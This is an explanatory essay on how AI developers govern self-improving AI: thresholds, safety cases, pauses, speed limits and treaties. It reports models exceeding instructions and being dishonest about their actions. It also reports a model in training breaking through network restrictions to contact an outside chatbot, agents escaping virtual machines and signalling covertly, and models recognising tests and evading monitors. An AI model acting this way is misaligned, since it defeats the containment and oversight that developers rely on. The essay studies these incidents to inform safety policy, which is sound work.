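The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to how much each researcher gets done. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

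In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because the company wants to detect progress that is speeding up. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools restored it to ninefold. The rate of progress would be double what it would have been without AI, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row (3 × 3 = 9), but it would be no higher than before the shortage. The choice is defensible, but it means the company could depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

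A few days before METR published its study of Anthropic's acceleration, the company said in an amended IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, quotes the passage. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had not yet identified any current model as over the threshold and was still evaluating the data. The company warned investors that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly and might miss the next one. It was also considering a change to the policy to keep people in control of how it develops new models.

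Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it crosses the threshold, but its commitments about rivals then apply, and outsiders must review any Risk Report redacted so heavily that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The company also plans to have complete logs of critical development work by then, and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble.

Hyperdimensional questions whether a doubling is the right warning sign. It argues that people have long used technologies to improve those same technologies, as when railways carried the materials for new railways, but that an AI that plans and builds its successor without real human control would be new and dangerous. That distinction matters for deciding what to forbid. But the doubling also measures how much time is left to prepare safeguards, and that time shrinks whether or not humans are in control.

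### Safety cases

A developer uses a threshold to determine when it needs better protection. To decide whether its protection is good enough, it can write a safety case, a method long used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer states a claim about safety, argues for it, and supports each step of the argument with evidence. It also records rebuttals, which are reasons the argument might fail, and answers them or narrows the claim.

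Most safety cases for AI combine three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. A containment argument is that the system might be able to cause the harm, but barriers and monitoring would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not try to cause the harm even if it had the chance.

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new coding agent:

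- Claim: over six months of internal use, the agent will not send a copy of its own weights outside the company.
- Argument: to do so it would have to reach the weights, get them onto the internet and avoid notice, and the company blocks each step.
- Evidence: engineers confirm that the agent's machines have no access to the weights and no internet connection. Another strong model spends two weeks trying to break out and fails. A monitor catches 97 of 100 escape attempts that staff have staged.
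- Rebuttals: the agent might steal an employee's password, and real attempts might be harder to spot than staged ones.

The company can address the worry about passwords by requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. It can't fully address the worry about staged attempts, so it might limit its claim to one month of use by a single team and then review the records.

As models improve, arguments that they are unable to cause harm are usually the first to fail, as Anthropic expects in its recommendations on sabotage by AI. An early safety case may rest mostly on what models cannot do, but later ones will need restrictions, monitoring and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive. Once AI does much of the research behind a safety case, the company wants people to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

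### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It described full safety cases as something to work towards. It also said that AI cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

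The guidelines cover alignment tests, containment, monitoring, and the ability to pause a run or undo its effects. They also call for "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the project has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a detailed commentary on the guidelines, the blogger thezvi proposes adding the board and ordinary technical staff so that approval does not rest with one layer of management. He also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

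By November, OpenAI's computer systems enforced part of this. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that researchers must link every job that runs AI agents to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room checks that each job is authorised before a model produces any output, and if the service fails, models produce nothing. This makes it harder to skip the paperwork, though the software cannot assess the quality of the safety case.

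OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out three stages for developing and releasing a model. Researchers first train and test it in closed environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to the public. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about the model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It has to rely more on alignment as the model gains wider access.

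Reviewing a model before staff start using it closes a gap in policies that apply only to releases. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model used only inside a company could harm outsiders or quietly distort research on its successor, for example by hiding inconvenient results.

OpenAI has shown that it can refuse a release. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than the previous version about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. But Altman said the model would not have been good for users, so the commercial case for releasing it was weak too. Cancelling a model that customers wanted and only the safety staff distrusted would be a harder test.

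### Who has to prove what

Threshold commitments and safety cases can put the burden of proof on different sides, which matters most when a test settles nothing.

Suppose 40 novices attempt a difficult laboratory step needed to make a virus, 20 with a model's help and 20 without. Six succeed with the model and three without it. The model may have doubled their chances, but a gap that small could easily be luck. Two companies could both read this result correctly and still act differently, because they have different rules for release. A company that may proceed unless someone shows that the model is dangerous would release it with ordinary safeguards, while one that must first show that the model is safe would hold it back or add stronger safeguards.

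The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. If L is the loss from releasing a dangerous model, C is the cost of waiting, and waiting would prevent the loss, then a developer should wait whenever the probability of danger is greater than C/L. If waiting costs $100 million and the harm would cost $100 billion, the developer should wait at any probability above 0.1%. If a test leaves a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss from releasing it is $5 billion, so the developer should wait even though the test has not shown that the model is dangerous.

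The risk of catastrophic harm favours requiring a developer to show that its model is safe before going on. That case is weaker if waiting would not prevent the harm, for instance because a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model. Anthropic uses this argument to justify making its promises depend on what its rivals do. The argument's strength depends on how close those rivals are to releasing such a model.

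Anthropic has treated unclear evidence as enough to trigger stricter requirements in one case but not in another. Before it released Claude Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that people might be able to use the model to make something like COVID. That possibility was enough for the company to turn on its ASL-3 protections. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which covered some of what crossing the threshold would have required. The stronger safeguards for Opus 4 were ready, so caution was much less of a burden on the company than a halt would have been.

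### Three weaknesses

The developer usually decides whether the conditions have been met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee oversees such decisions. These people know the systems best, but they are also aware of what their company would lose from a delay.

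Employees can provide some check on their company. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches anonymously, but this works only if people feel able to object. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that companies need a change of culture as well as new rules.

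Outsiders have less to lose by disagreeing with a developer. OpenAI has brought in six people for four months from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the four claims they will test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence, from Apollo's published reports, but it cannot remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. This is an improvement on self-assessment, though Apollo can criticise a decision but not block it.

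Developers also revise thresholds as their models approach them. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, when its models were nearing or passing the original limits, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its own.

Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with products, rather than wait for mature risk management. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list. His argument is a good reason to replace a bad test but a poor reason to remove the consequence of failing one, since the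 purpose of promising in advance was to resist later pressure. Anthropic does publish dated reasons for every change, which at least lets readers see which kind of change was made.

A safety case can also be logically valid but rest on a false premise. "The agent cannot attack outside systems because it has no internet connection" is a valid argument, but its premise would have been false in the Anthropic tests that a partner had connected to the internet by mistake. Evidence can also become weaker from one model to the next. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A safety case that relied on those tests and monitors would need more support for the newer model, even if the scores were the same.

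The best reply is that writing the argument down exposes its assumptions, so that someone can check the network cable or try to fool the monitor. OpenAI has its strongest models continually attack its containment for this reason. But people can't check assumptions they haven't noticed. Thezvi thinks that even full compliance with OpenAI's guidelines would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and OpenAI's comparison with aviation suggests that it sees much of the same gap.

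### What governments can require

Shared rules would ease the problem of competition between developers. OpenAI has proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards at each of several thresholds before going further. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has not specified where that threshold would lie or how a developer would pass it.

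The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for companies that offer general-purpose models there. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, carry out its own evaluation, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

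Developers who sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they agree to go ahead only if they meet them. The Act does not list dangerous capabilities with a safeguard for each, but a regulator can now challenge both the developers' criteria and their evidence.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though it is debatable how far this covers a company's internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. The Commission has a stronger legal basis for ordering a company to take a model off the European market than for stopping it from training the next one.

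## Slowing down or stopping

A delay lowers risk only if people use the time to produce protection that would not otherwise exist when dangerous capability arrives, and a simple model shows how much it can achieve. Let T be the time until someone builds a dangerous system if nobody slows down, S the time that the necessary safety work takes, and d the delay. Suppose that a catastrophe follows if the system arrives before people finish the work, and not otherwise. The delay then makes a difference only if the work takes longer than T but no longer than T + d:

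reduction in risk = P(T < S ≤ T + d)

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether a short delay is worth having, because they expect safety work to take different amounts of time. If the dangerous system is two years away, someone who thinks the work is equally likely to take any time up to ten years would put the risk at 80%, and would expect a two-year delay to lower it to 60%. Someone who is sure the work takes three years would expect the same delay to remove the risk, and someone who is sure it takes 20 would expect no benefit.

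Safety research may slow down during a pause if researchers need stronger models to study. Also, d is how long the dangerous system is delayed, which can be much shorter than the pause a company announces. A company that stops one kind of work usually continues the rest and makes up some of the time.

People use "slowing down" for at least four measures:

- A one-off pause stops a piece of work, such as a training run, until a set date or until staff have fixed a particular fault. It postpones later systems by its own length at most.
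- A waiting period bars a developer from using a new model to help build others until a number of days have passed. It starts again with every model.
- A speed limit caps how fast capability grows, or how much of some ingredient, such as computing power, developers may use for research. It works for as long as it is in force, provided someone can measure the thing it limits.
- A conditional halt stops all work on more capable systems until developers or governments have met stated conditions. It has no end date, which suits people who don't know how long the safety work will take, but it could last indefinitely if they can't agree on whether they have met the conditions.

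A waiting period delays a developer by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the older model. Suppose each new model makes a company's researchers 30% faster than the last one did. In a 60-day wait, they do work that would have taken about 46 days with the new model, so they lose about two weeks. But this delay recurs with every new model, whereas a one-off pause happens only once.

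### Amodei's change of mind

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

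That argument is good for alignment research but weaker for other kinds of preparation. Governments need years to write laws and negotiate treaties, and companies need a long time to secure their computers. Little of that work depends on having a strong model to study. For example, the European Commission could enforce its rules for the most capable models only from August 2026. A delay in AI development in 2023 would have brought the start of enforcement closer to the release of the models the rules were meant for.

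Two warning signs, early self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in, had changed Amodei's mind by September 2026. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He also thinks extra time would now be useful, because researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment. In terms of the model above, he thinks there is a good chance that S is only a little longer than T. He wants the time for public debate as well.

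Amodei's September plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access). Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei thought one possible agreement, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, was barely achievable, and compared it to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

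Infobae objected that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do on its own was let others watch its work, while any slowdown depended on other people. That was a fair objection in September, but by the end of November the company had begun to hold back some of its own work.

### The second essay and Anthropic's own delays

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for an American law on frontier AI. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

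One of his principles is a speed limit to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. But companies have used AI for years for simpler research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, so a law has to specify which uses it restricts. He suggests barring developers from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

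A wait like this gives people time to examine a model before it can distort the design of the next one. They may still miss problems, and 60 days may be too short for faults that appear only after long use.

Amodei also proposes that government should be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would work like a threshold commitment, except that the government would decide whether the developer has met the conditions.

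Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that this is well below the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, though he said the company might lengthen it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides for itself what counts. That boundary is hard to draw because some work, such as training a model to keep to its instructions over a long task, makes the model both safer and more useful.

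The company also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

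Global News reports that the delay let Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. This is the best evidence that Anthropic made use of the delay. It would be stronger if Anthropic had said how many of the issues were serious and how many its staff would have fixed without the delay.

How much these measures slow AI down is a separate matter. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the group's model to estimate the effect of waiting periods on two milestones:

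| Waiting period after each model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay, by contrast, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. The postponement is so short because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods until January, so they will start the training run with better methods than they had in November.

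These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on a model in which AI greatly speeds up its own development. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. The ranking is more dependable than the numbers. A short wait that repeatedly slows the use of AI in research can matter more than a longer pause in one part of the work.

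Tech Trenches argues that the delay is hard to prove, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October, and it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The writer still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, but the company alone decides when it is satisfied.

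### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped more of its work than Anthropic has, both times after something went wrong. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

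OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment. A significant number of other jobs had to wait until the company could move them to more secure systems.

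During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of code written by models, tightened network restrictions and used its own models to attack the new defenses. For models above a certain capability, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff were to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covered.

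That month, Anthropic contrasted itself with its rival, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

OpenAI's new controls failed about a month later. On 20 September a model in training had to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it probed the network restrictions, found a way through and contacted an outside chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shut-off did not work and that staff stopped the run manually two and a half hours after receiving an alert.

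The model did little harm, but OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company therefore stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack the system further to look for others. The second requirement was weak because OpenAI did not say how well the system had to withstand those attacks.

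OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It had added a second layer of network blocking and limited web requests to approved sites, but then decided to train frontier models with no live internet access. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company made this decision because its attacking agents had found flaws in almost every service that still had a limited connection.

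The agents also escaped from virtual machines, which isolate a job from the computer it runs on, and found a way to signal to one another through the timing of a processor's memory. Engadget reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and added checks for models that try to collaborate. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that Control Room, which checks each job's authorisation, can now also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

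OpenAI used both pauses to improve its defences. But after the August pause, its staff believed that no single failure would let a model reach the internet without authorisation, and the September incident exposed a gap in the restrictions on internet access. If a developer can't tell when it has finished the safety work, it can't reliably choose the length of a pause in advance. The pauses were also short compared with the delays Amodei thinks useful, and they improved containment more than alignment.

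In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, propose a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, rather than a pause. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They add that the September pause brought a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

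They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and with other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable. Diario TI also reports that OpenAI would rely on an agreement among laboratories, while Amodei wants a law.

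### What the employees asked for

In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

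Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would carry serious risks, and building an option to slow progress is a good way to deal with them. They test the first claim by dividing research into software engineering and research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The evidence of progress is strong for engineering and less clear for taste.

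Fist and Khan cite an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety, improving performance by 97%. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time, five to seven days. The result supports using AI for alignment research, at least where success can be measured numerically. However, Fist and Khan accept that shortages of computing power or data, or diminishing returns to research, could keep progress at its present rate even as AI does more of the work.

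On the second claim, they argue that automated research could bring dangerous capabilities forward and reduce human oversight. If jumps like the one to Claude Mythos came every week, defenders would have far less time to respond to each. For some dangers, such as engineered viruses, defences might not be ready. A company could also gain great power over everyone else if its internal models were far ahead of those the public could use.

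They conclude that the US government should prepare now, choosing measures that would do little damage if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but preparation lowers risk only if a government later decides to slow down in time. Someone also has to recognise when it is time to slow down, and a company might reach that point months before the public learns of the model involved.

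The letter left "pace" open to different meanings. Amodei says it means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders confirming this, and that it does not mean halting training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as changing the date when developers in a given country or group of countries build AI above a stated level of capability. This definition is more useful because one can ask whether the date moved. If Lifland's estimate is about right, Anthropic's six-week delay moved it very little, though the delay may have improved the company's security.

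### How good the evidence of acceleration is

How long a delay needs to be depends on how fast AI is improving, so METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace became important evidence for slowing down.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, measured on an index of many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The range for its overall estimate was slightly wider. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training computing power faster than before.

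Some of the uncertainty comes from the comparison with earlier progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, so the estimate might understate future progress.

The result also relies on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

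Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's heavy redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, though he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, but the redactions still leave lawmakers having to trust METR's judgment on a central fact in the debate.

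Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, doubts that the computing power used for training is the only kind that matters. AI companies also use enormous amounts to run the models that write code, design experiments and generate training data, and they have greatly expanded this use since METR's baseline period. If spending on computers is driving much of the acceleration, progress could slow when spending does. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up doesn't rule this out, since that AI has to run on those computers.

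In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is the most dramatic number, but also the weakest evidence. METR gave it little weight because people answered without much thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by as much. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

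METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the following 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The study supports planning for less time than most people expected, but it cannot support a date that precise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

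### The case for years

Lifland accepts much of Amodei's reasoning but thinks Amodei's remedy is far too small. He does not believe that developers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the research. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks such a slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

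He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate hard. If China seemed determined to race no matter what it was offered, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing, while their government tried to slow the Chinese projects.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to pace AI development. Amodei would block models that pass a threshold without being safe enough. Lifland expects people to dispute whether a model is safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He sees more promise in limiting how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could at least try to measure.

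He cites two proposals for a possible deal, the AI Futures Project's own plan and a draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Because members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify their use. People could keep using existing AI applications during the halt, which would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. The researchers conceded that governments did not yet have the political will for this, and that better methods could make the limits less effective.

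Any fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If developers make their methods three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, after two years the same chips can do the work of nine times as many. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits or stop the research that makes methods more efficient. The draft tries to stop the research, but a few people working on an idea are much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

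*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further by questioning the goal of building AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks this combination is dangerous and that people can have most of the benefits without it. For example, a system that designs proteins brilliantly but does nothing else would be a powerful tool that people could still control.

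He wants governments to track the computing power used to train and run AI, and to set hard caps on both uses. He thinks they could enforce the caps through the supply chain, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Makers of narrower or more controllable systems would get some protection from that liability.

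Aguirre would keep the restrictions even if alignment were solved, because obedient AI could still concentrate power in a few companies, put most people out of work or provoke a war between states that feared falling behind. He would allow more autonomous systems only after people had the scientific understanding and the institutions to manage them, and only if humanity as a whole chose to build them.

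Favouring tools is appealing, but it has become harder to do since he wrote. In March 2025 he could describe AI as lagging in autonomy. By late 2026 companies were selling general-purpose agents that worked alone for hours, so governments would have to either restrict products that many people already use, or allow those and restrict only systems that go beyond them.

### Recursion and rivals

In Hyperdimensional, Ball makes the most developed argument against restricting the use of AI in AI research. He wants laws and norms to prevent what he calls strong recursion, in which AI builds its successor without real human control, but he sees almost no evidence that it is happening. He notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people very often specified them.

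He accepts that weak recursion, in which people use AI to improve AI, could still make AI much more dangerous within about a year, so he supports audits, strict cybersecurity and embedded evaluators. But he opposes a ban on weak recursion. AI that is better at biology or chemistry could produce medicines and materials as well as weapons, and every frontier company relies on AI for monitoring, security and alignment research. Removing AI from AI research might therefore reduce safety as well as capability.

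This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against a waiting period. Anthropic's rule lets researchers use the new model for safety work immediately and the older model for everything. Amodei also treats recursion as a spectrum, with no clear point at which human control ends. As a model's proposals improved, staff might approve them more and more quickly, until their approval meant little. A government that waited for proof of strong recursion could easily act too late.

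A more difficult objection is that the United States could lose its lead. WPXI quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On Lifland's figures, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would postpone the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, the wait would use up between about 30% and 80% of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it, unless the United States lengthened its lead or China slowed down too.

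Amodei's second essay addresses this briefly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is a good defence of a six-week delay or a short waiting period, but it doesn't show how democratic countries could gain a year or two by themselves. Lifland's criticism seems right on this point.

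Neither government welcomed the September proposals. President Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the proposals as fearmongering that would disrupt the global governance of AI.

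These refusals may not be final. Amodei had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, so Beijing was responding to a plan whose author openly wanted to keep China behind. It might respond differently to an offer of equal limits. Later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay. But a hotline is much less than a treaty, and the first SALT agreement took two and a half years to negotiate. A unilateral pause of that length would last several times longer than the American lead.

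### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that nobody yet knows, so it would remain even if everyone had the same values. The most important of these facts is how long safety work takes. A developer could learn something about this by holding one model's capability fixed and working on its faults. If serious new faults kept turning up at the same rate after six months, Lifland's estimate of many years would look more plausible. If they became rare, and stayed rare when outsiders searched for them, Amodei's year or two might be enough.

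People also disagree about how much of that work researchers can do with current models. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that current ones are not. If the faults that matter appear only in stronger systems, researchers will learn less and less as a long halt goes on, and a slow advance would be more useful. If current models already have those faults, developers lose little by stopping now to study them.

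The rate of acceleration matters because it determines how soon any of this has to happen. Ball's point about computing power suggests one way to learn more. If companies' spending on computers levelled off and their models kept improving at the new rate, AI would be contributing more than he supposes. Anthropic could help by showing several independent groups the evidence it kept out of METR's report, even without publishing it.

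Nobody knows whether the United States and China could detect a secret AI project in time to respond. Negotiators could begin with a small trial in which each country lets inspectors count the chips in a few data centres and check what the chips are being used for. The trial would provide some evidence of how well the inspection technology works and how willing each government is to accept inspections. Neither country would have to give up its position to take part.

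## How several imperfect precautions can lower risk

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, how long safety work will take or whether rivals will hold back, so relying on one precaution would be rash. Developers already combine several. OpenAI, for example, uses network restrictions, monitoring and staged reviews. Combining precautions can lower risk in two ways, and confusing them can lead people to badly misjudge how safe a system is.

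Defence in depth means using several protections against the same harm, so that it occurs only if all of them fail. If a model tries to send its weights to an outside computer, network restrictions may block it, and if they don't, a monitor may raise the alarm in time. A portfolio of precautions covers different dangers, or different ways the facts might turn out. For example, a developer might use classifiers to block a terrorist's questions about viruses and monitoring to catch a model trying to escape, because neither precaution protects against the other danger.

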